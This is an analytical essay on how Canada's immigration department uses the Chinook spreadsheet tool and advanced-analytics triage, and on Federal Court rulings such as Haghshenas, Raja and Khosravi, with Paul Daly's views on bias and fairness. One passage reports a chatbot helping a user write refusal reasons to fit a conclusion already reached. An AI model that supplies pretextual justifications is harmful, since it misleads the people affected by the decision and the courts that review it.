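# Paul Daly on automation in Canadian immigration decisions: Chinook, advanced analytics and the Haghshenas case

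## How Chinook works and how courts review visa refusals

Chinook is a Microsoft Excel tool that visa officers at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) use to process applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. It copies applicants' details from IRCC's database into a spreadsheet and supplies pre-written reasons that officers can use for refusals. IRCC runs other systems, partly built by machine learning, that sort incoming files and approve parts of routine applications. Most immigration lawyers first heard of Chinook in 2021, when the government described it in an affidavit in the *Ocran* case. Refused applicants have since argued in the Federal Court that the tool makes their refusals unlawful.

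Paul Daly, a law professor at the University of Ottawa with a research chair in administrative law and governance, has commented on these cases on the blog *Administrative Law Matters*. Daly reports in *Bio* that courts in six countries have cited the blog and Daly's other writings more than 200 times. Daly's 2023 book, *A Culture of Justification*, is about *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada decision that also governs the visa cases.

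### What a refused applicant can ask the court to do

Officers often refuse a study permit because they doubt that the applicant will leave Canada when it expires. The applicant cannot appeal the refusal to a tribunal, but can ask the Federal Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the refusal was lawful but does not decide the application afresh. The applicant first needs the court's permission, called leave. If the applicant wins, the court usually sets the refusal aside and sends the file to a different officer, who may refuse again for better reasons. In *Inderpreet Singh v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration*, a 2025 study permit case, the Federal Court judge granted leave and ordered this remedy.

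Judges decide most of these cases by applying the reasonableness test from *Vavilov* (2019 SCC 65), which the Federal Court of Appeal describes as deferential but robust. The judge asks whether the decision's reasoning and result are transparent, intelligible and justified, regardless of whether the judge would have granted the permit. To pass, the decision must rest on a coherent chain of analysis that fits the facts and the law.

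Two refusals that officers processed with Chinook show the difference between a reasonable refusal and an unreasonable one. In *Mehrara*, the Federal Court (2024) reviewed the refusal of an application by Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering who wanted to take a master's in global management. Her study plan explained that the pandemic had halted her production company, and it listed the skills she needed to start another. The officer could not see a "logical progression" in this. Justice Battista found the refusal unreasonable because the officer had not explained why that conclusion should prevail over detailed evidence to the contrary.

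A year later, in *Juarez Lopez*, the Federal Court (2025) upheld a refusal on much the same ground. Ana Karen Juárez Lopez, a Mexican logistics worker with two degrees, had applied to study for a college diploma in personal fitness training. She cited a growing passion for fitness and a plan to open a fitness centre with her father. Justice Grammond called her explanations "extremely vague". The officer gave only three sentences of reasons, but officers can be brief if the court can understand why they decided as they did. They must, however, give the reasons themselves. Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court remits case*, reports that in *Bista*, a study permit case, the court refused to let the minister's lawyer fill gaps in the officer's reasoning afterwards.

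On the other ground, procedural fairness, the court asks whether the process was fair in all the circumstances, not whether the reasons were good. Visa applicants usually lose on this ground because they are entitled to little procedural protection. Courts have reasoned that a foreign national has no right to a visa, must prove the case for one, and can normally apply again. Yazdani (2026), in *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals*, reads the January 2026 decision in *Kamyab* as reinforcing that low threshold. An officer does not normally have to warn an applicant that the evidence seems weak.

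Fairness can, however, require an officer who suspects that evidence is false to let the applicant respond. In *Akaya*, a case that the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association (CILA) summarises, the officer doubted the authenticity of documents about a family link and gave the applicant no such chance. Justice Tsimberis held that this was unfair. Mehrara argued similarly that her officer had disbelieved her without admitting it. Her argument failed because nothing in the reasons suggested that the officer thought her untruthful.

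Since July 29, 2025, IRCC has sent the officer's decision note with most refusals of temporary residence, according to its *Explaining application refusals* (2025). Applicants therefore see more of the reasoning before they decide whether to go to court. IRCC may remove sensitive passages from the note, so it tells applicants who go to court to state that they have not received reasons, which allows the court to request the complete version.

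### Why IRCC built the tool

IRCC keeps its immigration files in the Global Case Management System (GCMS). To review an application there, an officer has to move through several screens, and each can be slow to load, especially at offices abroad with poor internet connections. Meanwhile, according to figures IRCC gave the court in *Ocran*, overseas temporary resident applications grew by 109 per cent from 2011 to 2019, work permit applications by 147 per cent and study permit applications by 222 per cent (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*).

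Chinook began as an in-house workaround that a team of immigration officers and technical staff wrote in Visual Basic for Applications, the programming language built into Excel. Andie Daponte, a member of that team and the IRCC director who swore the *Ocran* affidavit, said under cross-examination that they had at first developed it without oversight from legal experts. IRCC deployed it in March 2018. In its briefing for a parliamentary committee, *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), the department treats 2018 as a pilot, dates the official launch to 2019 and describes use of the tool as optional.

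In a December 2020 sample study of its overseas offices, IRCC reported an efficiency gain of 18–30 per cent from Chinook. In *Processing aids*, it claims increases in processing volume of up to 35 per cent, depending on the office. The higher number is a best case for single offices, so the sample study is the better guide to Chinook's general effect, though IRCC's briefing does not give the sample size or method. IRCC attributes the gain partly to less waiting for screens and partly to "shorter review time per application", but does not say how much came from each. If most of the gain came from less waiting for pages to load, it harmed no one, but if officers spent less time reading, they may have reviewed applications less carefully.

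### One application, out of GCMS and back

Mehrara's application is a useful example because the officer's GCMS notes include the line "File processed with the assistance of Chinook 3+" and the judgment describes the steps.

Chinook first extracts the applicant's details from GCMS, such as age, gender, marital status, citizenship and purpose of visit. It places them in a spreadsheet with other applicants' details, and an officer receives a batch of applications as a workload. Balakrishnan reports that assistants can beforehand summarise an applicant's finances and travel history in the spreadsheet for the officer who will decide.

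The officer reviews the file in Module 3, which displays the information in columns by category. The forms and supporting documents stay in GCMS. Officers can open them while working in Chinook, and IRCC instructs them to do so. In *Chinook*, Meurrens quotes the message that appears when an officer starts the program, which warns that the display "does not replace reviewing documents". Daponte testified that the final decision-maker has to review everything and agree with any assistant's notes. But Chinook does not record whether the officer opened the files in GCMS.

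Some columns show risk indicators and keywords alongside the applicant's own data. Risk indicators alert officers to a trend or a factor of concern. Keywords can do the same, or can mark a file for faster handling because the applicant is travelling to, for example, a wedding or a conference. Officers submit both for entry in a separate indicator module. In *CIMM* (2022), a later briefing to the same committee, IRCC adds that it does not use keywords to sort applications. The Federal Court found in *Mehrara* that IRCC can also adopt risk indicators from patterns that a separate data-mining program detects in past applications. IRCC withholds specific keywords from the public on the ground that publishing them could encourage fraud. When a file has no flag, GCMS shows "N/A", as it did for Mehrara.

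While reading, the officer can type working notes into the spreadsheet. A user manual compares them to a "post-it note", a reminder that a file needs a particular action.

The officer then decides in Module 4. For a refusal, a window called the notes generator lists possible grounds, and the officer's selections produce suggested wording that the officer can edit or discard. According to the start-up message, the generator is an aid for general "bona fide" refusals, in which the officer doubts that the applicant is a genuine temporary visitor, and officers should write an individual note where the suggested text does not match their reasons. Daponte acknowledged that the system does not provide for a manager to check afterwards how an officer used the generator.

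Finally, the decision, reasons, risk indicators and flagged keywords go into GCMS, which remains the official record. The working notes are not transferred, and IRCC has told officers to delete the spreadsheets daily. In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, an IRCC official defended this arrangement to parliamentarians, saying the department keeps the determination and its rationale whether an officer works in Chinook, in GCMS or on paper.

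### Whether officers still use it

IRCC has been planning to replace Chinook almost since the tool became public. By October 2021 it had signed a contract of roughly $1.8 million with the consulting firm Accenture for a product "to replace Chinook", and some offices were already using a web or cloud version. Later progress is hard to follow. In IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a committee briefing dated February 2024, the department describes the move to the cloud as in early development and expects to finish it in 2023, so the text was evidently copied from an older document. IRCC says the cloud version performs the same functions with better privacy and security. If so, the move would change little for applicants.

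IRCC is also replacing GCMS. IRCC's *COW* (2025), a June 2025 briefing, reported that the department had completed the last major procurement for a new case management platform, which would start with some economic immigration programs and the visitor program. By October, IRCC's *CIMM* (2025) had named Express Entry, a route to permanent residence for skilled workers, as the first program to use it, beginning in 2026. A platform that loads quickly and shows a whole file on one screen would remove the original reason for Chinook.

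That had not visibly happened by late 2026. The refusal in *Juarez Lopez* carried the Chinook 3+ note, and IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), from February, still describes the tool in the present tense. So does *Visa Refused by Chinook or a "Boilerplate" Letter?* (Mortazavi, 2026), a law-firm guide from October, though such a guide is weak evidence of what software officers use. Chinook is probably still in use, perhaps in a cloud version at some offices.

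### IRCC's position and the lawyers' objection

Since 2021, IRCC has consistently said that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence, advanced analytics or decision-making algorithm, and that it neither makes nor recommends decisions. IRCC says officers make the decisions, after a review no less thorough than before. There is little to dispute in IRCC's first claim, and Daly, in *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also thinks that the technology "probably should not be described as artificial intelligence". However, IRCC also says that the spreadsheet displays annotations from its analytics systems and other automated tools, such as a note that the applicant is a minor or has another application open. Output from those systems can therefore reach the officer through Chinook.

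Lawyers who object to Chinook are mostly concerned with how it shapes an officer's review, rather than with any use of AI. Karina Juma, a co-founder of a group that monitors AI in immigration, told Mach (2026), in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*, that a tool has in effect made a recommendation if the way it presents information leads an officer to a different result. Bellissimo (2026), in *Drawing the Line*, accepts that Chinook may not be a predictive model but argues that it "materially" structures the officer's review. Will Tao, another co-founder of the group, has pointed to Chinook's columns, which show the officer an applicant's age and nationality apart from the story in the applicant's documents. The generator of ready-made reasons is a further concern because it opens only for refusals and makes a refusal quick to write up.

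This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The closest evidence is the study permit refusal rates in the *Ocran* court file, which Balakrishnan reports: 31 per cent in 2016, 33 in 2017, 34 in 2018, 40 in 2019 and 53 in 2020. On the advice of government counsel, Daponte did not answer when asked whether Chinook had caused the increase. But the rise began before the tool existed, and the largest jump came in the first year of the pandemic. The mix of applicants may also have changed as their numbers grew. A better test would compare officers who used Chinook with colleagues in the same office who did not, which was possible in principle because use was optional. Daponte could not say how many officers were using it.

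It is easier to show that refusals are generic than to show why. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who represented Mehrara, told Mach that some clients file very complete applications and receive refusals unrelated to their evidence. Ziaie Moayyed attributed this to both the technology and pressure on officers to work faster. The court does not treat stock wording as a fault in itself. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) discusses *Safarian*, a 2023 case in which the officer's notes consisted largely of boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical, but accepted that an officer may use standard language after actually considering the facts.

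It is harder to show that an officer did not consider the evidence, because courts presume that a decision-maker has looked at all of it and the applicant has to rebut that presumption. Juárez Lopez pointed out that the officer's reasons and the note about Chinook bore the same time stamp in GCMS. Justice Grammond replied that this did not show how long the officer had spent on the file.

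## How advanced analytics sorts applications, and Daly's concerns about bias

An application may pass through sorting and approval systems that IRCC calls advanced analytics before an officer opens it. These systems are separate from Chinook. In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Use in the Government of Canada*, Daly (2023) ranks them as by far the most sophisticated of the federal government's publicly documented automated systems. Daly relied on web searches from 2021 and on the impact assessments that departments publish about their automated systems, and IRCC's practice has since changed in some respects.

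### How the visitor-visa system works

An applicant for a visitor visa has to pass two tests. Eligibility concerns the conditions of the visa, such as whether the applicant is likely to leave Canada on time. Admissibility concerns bars to entry, such as a criminal record. The system deals only with eligibility. In Daly's description, a file passes through four steps:

1. The system screens out any file with a complexity indicator, such as travel with a minor, and leaves it to an officer.
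2. It sorts the remaining files into three bins, for low, medium and higher complexity.
3. It approves eligibility for every file in the low-complexity bin. Officers decide eligibility for the other two.
4. An officer checks admissibility on every file and makes the final decision.

The system cannot refuse anyone. The officer who checks admissibility can also overturn an automatic approval of eligibility, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*.

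IRCC began testing the system in 2018 on online applications from China and India. According to McEvenue and Mann (2021), in *Developing guidance for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, the department's data scientists started with China and trained a model on more than 180,000 applications that the Beijing office had decided between 2015 and 2017. McEvenue was a director at IRCC and Mann a government lawyer. The data scientists looked for factors that had led officers to approve almost unanimously. These factors became rules, which a senior officer reviewed and approved.

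Most of the machine learning takes place before an application arrives. The live system applies if-then rules, and IRCC says the system does not create new rules on its own. Applicants whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, for example, can qualify for the fast route, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). IRCC does not publish the full rules, so applicants cannot see how the system sorted their applications.

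By the time McEvenue and Mann wrote, the system had sorted over 160,000 applications and approved eligibility in more than 55,000 of them, about a third. IRCC later reported that it could assess the eligibility of simple files 87 per cent faster this way.

### Spousal sponsorship and the conventional marriage

In spring 2021 IRCC introduced a similar system for permanent residence applications from people in Canada whose spouse or common-law partner sponsors them. It can approve the eligibility of both partners, but again only an officer can refuse. Daly reports that IRCC based its models on past positive decisions, which led to his first concern.

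Officers have to judge whether a relationship is genuine. A couple who courted, got engaged, held a wedding, moved in together and perhaps had children will seldom raise doubts. Daly points out that such cases are "easy" only because they match social norms about marriage. A system that learns from past approvals is therefore likely to favour conventional couples. Daly adds that officers have the same biases, and leaves open whether the efficiency gain outweighs the harm of building those biases into a system.

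Daly bases his argument here on the system's design and offers no data on which couples it approves. An unconventional couple can still succeed if the system does not approve their application, because an officer then assesses it. But they miss the faster route and may face closer scrutiny.

The Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) reports that, in 2022, applications in the spousal system took 7.7 months on average with an automatic eligibility approval and 9.5 months without one. The system sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to manual processing, and these applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Applications from Indian and South Korean citizens were automatically approved more often, and decided faster, than average.

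IRCC had meant to spend some of the time it saved on the manual files, so that everyone would wait less. Instead, under pressure to meet higher admission targets, it finished the automatically approved files first. In its reply, *Examine Differential Outcomes in Processing Times* (2023), IRCC argued that equal waiting times were not possible. Files can need manual review because information is missing, because officers rarely see civil documents from a particular region, or because a dependent child is involved. IRCC promised to monitor the gap and, if more resources could narrow it, to prepare a plan by April 2024.

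The Auditor General accepted that the manual files might be more complex, but found that IRCC had not examined how much of the delay this explained. The audit therefore shows that the system benefited some nationalities more than others, but not that it treated equally complex files differently. It did not test Daly's point about unconventional marriages. It does fit his argument about facial recognition that people are burdened when a tool disproportionately subjects their group to extra procedures, even if the final decision is in their favour.

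### Do officers become stricter with the files they keep?

Daly's second concern is that once the system has handled the straightforward files, officers may examine the remaining ones more closely than before, and perhaps refuse more of them. Teresa Scassa, another law professor at the University of Ottawa, similarly suggests in National Magazine's *Automatic for the people* that an officer who knows a file did not qualify for automatic approval may be less likely to approve it. She calls this automation bias, the undue influence of a system's output on the person who uses it.

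An example with invented numbers shows how the system changes officers' workload. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 800 merit approval. Without the system, 80 per cent of the files officers see are approvable. If the system approves 400 of those 800, officers receive the other 600 files. Of these, 400 merit approval, so the approvable share falls to 67 per cent.

If the officers keep to their old standard, they refuse the same 200 people as before, but their refusal rate rises from 20 to 33 per cent. A higher rate therefore does not in itself show that they have become stricter. However, officers who now refuse one file in three may start to expect problems. If this led them to wrongly refuse just 5 per cent of the 400 approvable files, 20 people would miss out on visas they should have received.

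One of IRCC's safeguards is that officers in the spousal system do not learn which rules the model uses or what its analysis found. Daly presumes that IRCC fears officers would otherwise be more likely to refuse files that lack the features that trigger approval. He accepts that officers may come to recognise low-complexity files, but notes that they could learn to do this from experience anyway.

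Although officers do not see the rules, an officer who has to assess eligibility can usually infer that the system did not approve it. IRCC teaches officers that a file without automatic approval does not have to be refused, and this training would have little point if they could not tell which files these were.

A second safeguard, which IRCC used in the visitor-visa pilot, makes that inference less certain. Officers received a random sample of about 10 per cent of the automatic approvals without knowing how the system had classified them. In the invented example, this would add 40 approvable files to the officers' 600, so 440 of 640 would be approvable, or about 69 per cent instead of 67. To get back to 80 per cent, IRCC would have to send all 400 automatic approvals to officers and give up the time it had saved.

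The sample is more useful for checking whether officers agree with the system. McEvenue and Mann describe it as a daily review of 10 per cent of the cases the system processed, and they report that officers agreed with the system's decisions 99.5 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all 55,000 automatic approvals, officers would have disagreed with about 275. This is good evidence that the system seldom approves people whom officers would refuse.

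It is much weaker evidence on Daly's two concerns. If a model has learned officers' own preference for conventional couples, officers will agree with it. A sample of automatic approvals also contains none of the harder files, so it cannot show whether officers have become stricter with them. A better test would give some of the harder files to officers who still receive an unsorted mix, and compare the decisions.

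Daly could not tell whether IRCC had kept the blind sample for visitor visas after the pilot, or whether it used one for spousal cases. He argued that IRCC should at a minimum give officers randomly chosen applications that the system had approved, without telling them about the approval. In a later impact assessment, which Daly quotes, IRCC described continuing monitoring of whether officers reach the same positive decisions as the system. Daly thought IRCC had designed this monitoring, along with its practice of keeping the rules from officers, to meet "precisely the concerns" in the note. IRCC also told a parliamentary committee in May 2022 that it still redirected "a certain percentage" of visitor-visa files selected for approval to full human review. It did not give the percentage or say whether the officers knew which files these were.

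### The power to automate and its limits

IRCC's legal authority for these systems is section 186.1 of the *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001). Under subsection 5, which Parliament added in 2015, the minister or an officer may use an automated system "to make a decision or determination". That wording is not limited to approvals, so IRCC's rule against automatic refusals is a policy that this subsection would allow it to change.

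In 2022 the government proposed to give itself a similar power over citizenship applications. Daly told National Magazine that officials commonly want such authority before they use machine learning, but called it "only one part of the picture". Officials must also comply with administrative law, the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making.

Section 186.1 does not settle whether the use of an automated system complies with administrative law or the Charter. Under administrative law, the decision must still be reasonable and the process fair, so McEvenue and Mann advise that an officer should review the whole file and not treat a system's flag as decisive. The Charter prohibits discrimination, which can enter a model indirectly. For example, they note that an applicant's address can act as a proxy for ethnic origin or religion.

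The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire about matters such as a system's design, data and effect on people's rights. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. The Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) strengthened the rules on bias testing and required departments to publish the findings of a peer review, or a summary of them, before launching a system. Existing systems had until April 2024 to comply.

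IRCC's *Inquiry of Ministry* (2023), a reply to a member of Parliament, lists seven published assessments, all at level 2. For visitor visas, IRCC had argued that the impact was low because a refused applicant can apply again. The spousal system has the same rating, although McEvenue and Mann think the stakes are higher for applicants seeking permanent residence. Both systems may be rated level 2 because neither can refuse an application.

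Compliance with the Directive did not prevent the unequal waiting times. The Auditor General found that IRCC had assessed the spousal system as required, commissioned a peer review and planned quality checks to verify that the system's decisions matched an officer's. But after launch, IRCC did not monitor whether the system shortened the wait for all applicants.

### What the systems do in 2026

IRCC has extended automatic approval well beyond the pilot. Since January 2022 it has used three visitor-visa models: one for China, one for India and one for all other countries. In May 2024 it added two tools for spouses and partners overseas. According to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, its automation has assessed more than 7 million applications. The main programs in IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* are as follows.

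| Type of application | What the system can approve | Who or what produced the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visas from overseas | Eligibility | Officers and machine learning |
| Visitor records, for visitors already in Canada | Eligibility | Officers and machine learning |
| Spouses and partners, in Canada and overseas | Eligibility of both partners | Officers and machine learning |
| Privately sponsored refugees | The sponsor's part only | Officers |
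| Work permit extensions and post-graduation work permits | Eligibility | Officers |
| Electronic travel authorizations | The whole application, in some cases | Officers |
| Study permits | Nothing; it only assigns files to officers | Officers |

An officer looks at every file except electronic travel authorizations and some applications under the temporary program for Ukrainians. Daly wrote that IRCC had extended the spousal model to refugee sponsorship. Officers wrote all the rules for refugee sponsorship, so Daly's concern about learning from past decisions applies less directly there. It applies even less to study permits, the subject of *Mehrara* and *Juarez Lopez*, where the system does not approve any applications.

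Since 2023, IRCC has also used a machine-learning tool, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, to look for signs of fraud rather than grounds for approval. The tool finds patterns in cases where officers have confirmed that applicants tried to misuse a program. IRCC uses these patterns to select incoming applications for further verification, but does not share the tool's output directly with the officers who decide them. The tool can learn only from fraud that officers have found, so if they checked documents from some countries more often, those countries may be over-represented in the patterns.

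Daly concluded in 2023 that federal use of AI lay somewhere between dystopia and utopia. Machines were not making life-or-death decisions, but most uses were too far removed from decisions to bring the quick and accurate government that enthusiasts promised. Daly also wrote that technology was "rarely if ever displacing human decision-making". This is still true of refusals in 2026, but it already understated automation's role in approvals during the visitor-visa pilot, when the system replaced the officer's judgment on eligibility in about a third of the files.

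## What the court held in Haghshenas, and whether the reasoning holds

The court did not rule on Chinook in *Ocran*, the case that introduced most immigration lawyers to the tool. In December 2020, an officer at the Canadian consulate in Shanghai refused Abigail Ocran, who was from Ghana, a permit to study business administration at a college in Calgary. She did not complain about Chinook in court, but the minister raised it. IRCC does not keep the Chinook spreadsheets, so they are not in the certified tribunal record, the file that the decision-maker must give the court on judicial review. The minister wanted the court to decide whether this made such records deficient, and filed an affidavit explaining the tool.

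The law professor Gideon Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, describes *Ocran* as a test case in which IRCC hoped to get judicial approval for Chinook. The Federal Court did not give that approval. Justice Little (2022) pointed out that Ocran and the minister did not disagree about the record, and that the minister accepted that the Chinook questions had no bearing on the merits of her case. He left those questions for a case with "a live dispute on the facts" and upheld the refusal on ordinary grounds.

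### The refusal of Majid Haghshenas

A year later an applicant did object to Chinook. Majid Haghshenas, a 33-year-old Iranian, planned to start a business in British Columbia that would install and service elevators and escalators. In October 2021 he applied for a work permit under C11, a category for entrepreneurs and self-employed people. C11 applicants have to show that their work would bring Canada a significant benefit and that they will leave on time.

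An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused the application in March 2022. The officer's GCMS notes, which the Federal Court (2023) reproduced in full, deal almost entirely with the business plan. Haghshenas forecast a first-year profit of more than $540,000 but gave no evidence of potential clients or contracts. He had based his revenue on an average share of the market, which the officer called speculative. The plan budgeted for an office but not for a warehouse, and put the engineer's salary below the provincial average. There was also no proof that the company had registered as a licensed contractor. The officer concluded that the plan did not offer Canada a significant benefit. The officer then concluded, without explaining the connection, that Haghshenas might not leave, which was the only reason given in the refusal letter.

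Haghshenas challenged the use of Chinook on grounds of both fairness and reasonableness. On fairness, he argued that the officer had reached the decision with the help of artificial intelligence "generated by Microsoft", by which he meant Chinook. He also complained that IRCC had taken nearly five months and that the officer should have sent him a letter about any concerns before refusing. On reasonableness, he questioned Chinook's reliability and argued that no decision made with it could be reasonable until IRCC explained to all stakeholders how machine learning had replaced human input and how this affected results.

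Justice Brown dismissed the case on March 31, 2023, three days after the hearing. He held that officers owe work permit applicants little procedural fairness, and that neither the delay nor the use of AI was relevant to that duty. A visa officer, not software, had made the decision. He agreed that the decision had "input assembled by artificial intelligence", but said the court had to look at the record and the decision and determine whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". He wrote that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance". He said he had already dealt with the reasonableness argument under fairness, and repeated that the use of AI was irrelevant.

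The rest of the challenge failed. Haghshenas had returned to Iran from trips to France, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and his wife and children were not going to Canada with him. The officer mentioned none of this in the notes, but Justice Brown presumed that the officer had considered it. He declined to reweigh the evidence. An immigration case can go to the Federal Court of Appeal only if the judge certifies a question, and neither side proposed one. The ruling is therefore that of a single trial-level judge, which other judges of the court will usually follow but do not have to.

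### Whether Chinook is artificial intelligence

Justice Brown cited no evidence for his statement that AI had assembled the input. Haghshenas got at least one fact about Chinook wrong, since IRCC's own staff wrote it, not Microsoft. If the evidence included IRCC's denial that Chinook contains AI, the judge could have answered more simply that Chinook has no machine learning that could have replaced human input. He instead accepted what Haghshenas said about the technology and held that it made no difference, which was a broader ruling than the case needed.

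In its February 2024 committee briefing, IRCC complained that several recent Federal Court decisions had linked Chinook to AI despite the department's public statements. Yet its next point cited *Haghshenas*, which makes that link, as confirmation that an officer's use of Chinook is irrelevant. The briefing does not mention that the judge thought he was dealing with AI.

In a post introducing the case on Administrative Law Matters (2023), Daly called Chinook "an AI system". In the later post on *Mehrara*, Daly doubted that the term fits and gave Chinook as an example of a "less sophisticated type of automation". The later description is more accurate, since ordinary spreadsheet programming can do everything Chinook is known to do.

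Whether Chinook is called AI hardly matters to someone challenging it, because if a court can ignore AI's role in assembling an officer's input, it can also ignore a spreadsheet's. But the label could matter a good deal to people challenging IRCC's other systems, some of which do use machine learning. The government could cite *Haghshenas* in defence of those systems, even though the tool in that case was a spreadsheet. *Aye-Aye to AI* (2023), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, has already encouraged this wide reading with a subtitle saying that the court "affirms the assistance of artificial intelligence" in administrative decisions.

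Torkin Manes' *When AI Starts Making Administrative Decisions*, from another law firm, is more cautious. It asks how far a tribunal may delegate its decisions to AI and whether courts will examine biases in a system, and it rightly considers most such questions unresolved. If IRCC's fraud-pattern tool selected an application for extra checks because of the applicant's nationality, a later judge could fairly decline to apply Justice Brown's ruling, because he did not consider anything of that kind.

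Justice Brown thought that AI had been involved and upheld the refusal regardless. HR Insider's *Is a Decision Maker's Use of AI Unfair* therefore goes too far in the other direction when it presents *Haghshenas* and *Kumar*, a 2024 case in which the applicant also challenged Chinook on both grounds, as examples of a rule that using non-AI software is fair, so that fairness depends first on whether the software is AI. That reading fits IRCC's description of Chinook but not Justice Brown's reasoning.

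### Process and substance

The remark about process and substance is the weakest part of the judgment. Procedural fairness is about process, so a judge cannot answer a fairness complaint by saying that the complaint puts process first. Justice Brown had explained earlier that courts decide fairness for themselves, without the deference they show on reasonableness. Yet he applied the reasonableness test to the fairness argument about Chinook, then answered the reasonableness argument by referring back to what he had said on fairness.

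The judge also relied on an officer having made the decision, which is hard to reconcile with his view that AI use is irrelevant. If it matters that a person made the decision, then how it was made matters at least to that extent. He does not say what would follow if software had decided, and he does not mention section 186.1 of the immigration statute, which lets an officer use an automated system to make a decision.

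Good reasons do not guarantee a fair process. Suppose two officers refuse the same application in identical words, one after reading every document and the other after reading one row of a spreadsheet and choosing sentences that seemed to fit. A judge who looks only at the reasons and the file has to treat the two refusals alike, even though in the second case nobody considered what the applicant had submitted.

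Daly's *Chat GPT4* shows how easily reasons can come after a conclusion, though it was not a comment on *Haghshenas*. In the post, which appeared on the blog Administrative Law Matters shortly before the ruling, Daly asked the chatbot to draft a student visa refusal. The draft cited conflicting information from an imaginary applicant about the length of the stay. Daly then asked what to write if the applicant had a clear and detailed plan but the officer was not persuaded by it. The chatbot suggested citing a lack of evidence to support the plan instead. Daly has nevertheless become "increasingly bullish" about AI in public administration. In *You Couldn't Make it Up*, a 2026 post on the same blog, Daly recalls suggesting that generative AI could help officials give better reasons than they would write alone, and warning that a "lazy decision-maker" might let it make the decision.

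Existing fairness law also covers at least one way a tool could make the process unfair. In *Ocran*, Justice Little repeated the rule that an officer who relies on something outside the permit requirements may have to tell the applicant and invite a reply, because the applicant could not have known it was relevant. A risk indicator in Chinook could introduce such information. If the indicator counted against applicants who had never heard of it, the process could be unfair even if the written reasons were sensible. Justice Brown's statement that AI is irrelevant to fairness is too broad to allow for this.

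*Dhaliwal*, a 2025 work permit case, offers some support for Justice Brown's approach. The applicant argued that the use of Chinook had infringed his right to be heard, because the refusal contained no analysis of his evidence. Justice Grant of the Federal Court replied that a failure to consider evidence is "not so much a question of fairness, but reasonableness", whatever technology the officer used. In any case, the officer had not overlooked anything, since Dhaliwal had submitted no evidence of family ties outside Canada. On this view, Justice Brown was right to turn to reasonableness if Haghshenas's real complaint was that nobody had considered his application properly. But this reasoning does not address a hidden risk indicator, where the complaint is that the applicant had no chance to respond.

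The best defence of the result in *Haghshenas* is that the applicant did not show any specific way Chinook had made the process unfair. He did not identify a document that the tool had kept from the officer, or a flag that had counted against him. He wanted IRCC to justify the technology in general before using it on anyone, but judicial review exists to test individual decisions. Karas and Asadi read the case this way, as confirming only that a "generalised objection" to Chinook is not enough and that an applicant must connect the tool to a concrete error.

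The officer's notes support this defence, although they contain some stock wording. The notes in *Haghshenas*, *Mehrara* and *Dhaliwal* all include the fragment "Weighing the factors in this application", with the same misplaced full stop, which suggests that officers copied it from a template. But the passages in *Haghshenas* about warehouse space and contractor registration could only have come from reading the applicant's business plan, so somebody had looked at the main document, whatever Chinook contributed.

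The refusal probably deserved to stand, but on the narrower ground that Haghshenas had not proved that the use of AI affected the decision. Justice Brown instead said that the use of AI was irrelevant, which would defeat even an applicant who could prove such an effect.

### How other judges have dealt with Chinook

The narrower reason appears in *Raja*, which the Federal Court (2023) decided less than two months later. Afzal Raja, a restaurant owner from Iran, had applied in the same C11 category to open a Pakistani restaurant in Georgina, Ontario. Raja, who had the same lawyer as Haghshenas, argued that Chinook extracts information on many applications at once and generates notes in "a fraction of the time" of a normal review, so his application had not been adequately assessed.

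Justice Ahmed said that Raja had been free to show how Chinook had made the assessment of his case unfair, but had provided no evidence of a connection. He also observed that the tool is not intended to assess evidence or make decisions, and that Raja had offered nothing to contradict this. He did not cite *Haghshenas* or say that the tool was irrelevant.

Raja might have tried to blame Chinook for one error in his refusal. The officer wrote that the company's articles of incorporation did not list Raja as a director, but they did. Justice Ahmed called this minor, because the officer had other grounds and still could not tell how much of the company Raja owned. The error would not have been strong evidence against Chinook, because the officer discussed the articles in some detail, which suggests a misreading rather than a failure to open them.

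Two weeks after *Raja*, Kimia Khosravi won a case that an officer had processed with Chinook, and she did not have to prove anything about Chinook to win. Khosravi, an Iranian with an engineering background and an MBA, had left the oil and gas industry to work in tourism. She wanted to take a one-year diploma in hotel and tourism management at Niagara College and then build a resort hotel on family land in northern Iran. The officer refused her in three stock sentences, which said that she had already studied at a higher level, that the program seemed redundant, and that it was not reasonable given its cost.

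In 2023, Justice Grammond of the Federal Court found that these sentences did not fit her facts. Someone who changes career may well need a lower qualification in the new field, and guiding tourists is different from running a hotel. It seemed to him from the notes that the officer had picked out a few facts and then "generated boilerplate reasons by ticking boxes". The Chinook notes generator works in much the same way, although he said he did not know whether it had caused the problem. He added that an officer who uses such a tool must still consider the whole application, especially the study plan. If the tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application", the decision "may well be unreasonable". He set the refusal aside.

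*Khosravi* can be reconciled with the result in *Haghshenas*, because in both cases the judge decided by examining the reasons. It is harder to reconcile with the word "irrelevant", because Justice Grammond treated the tool as a possible explanation for bad reasons, and therefore as something a judge may want to know about. His approach is preferable because it allows evidence about a tool without assuming that the tool is at fault.

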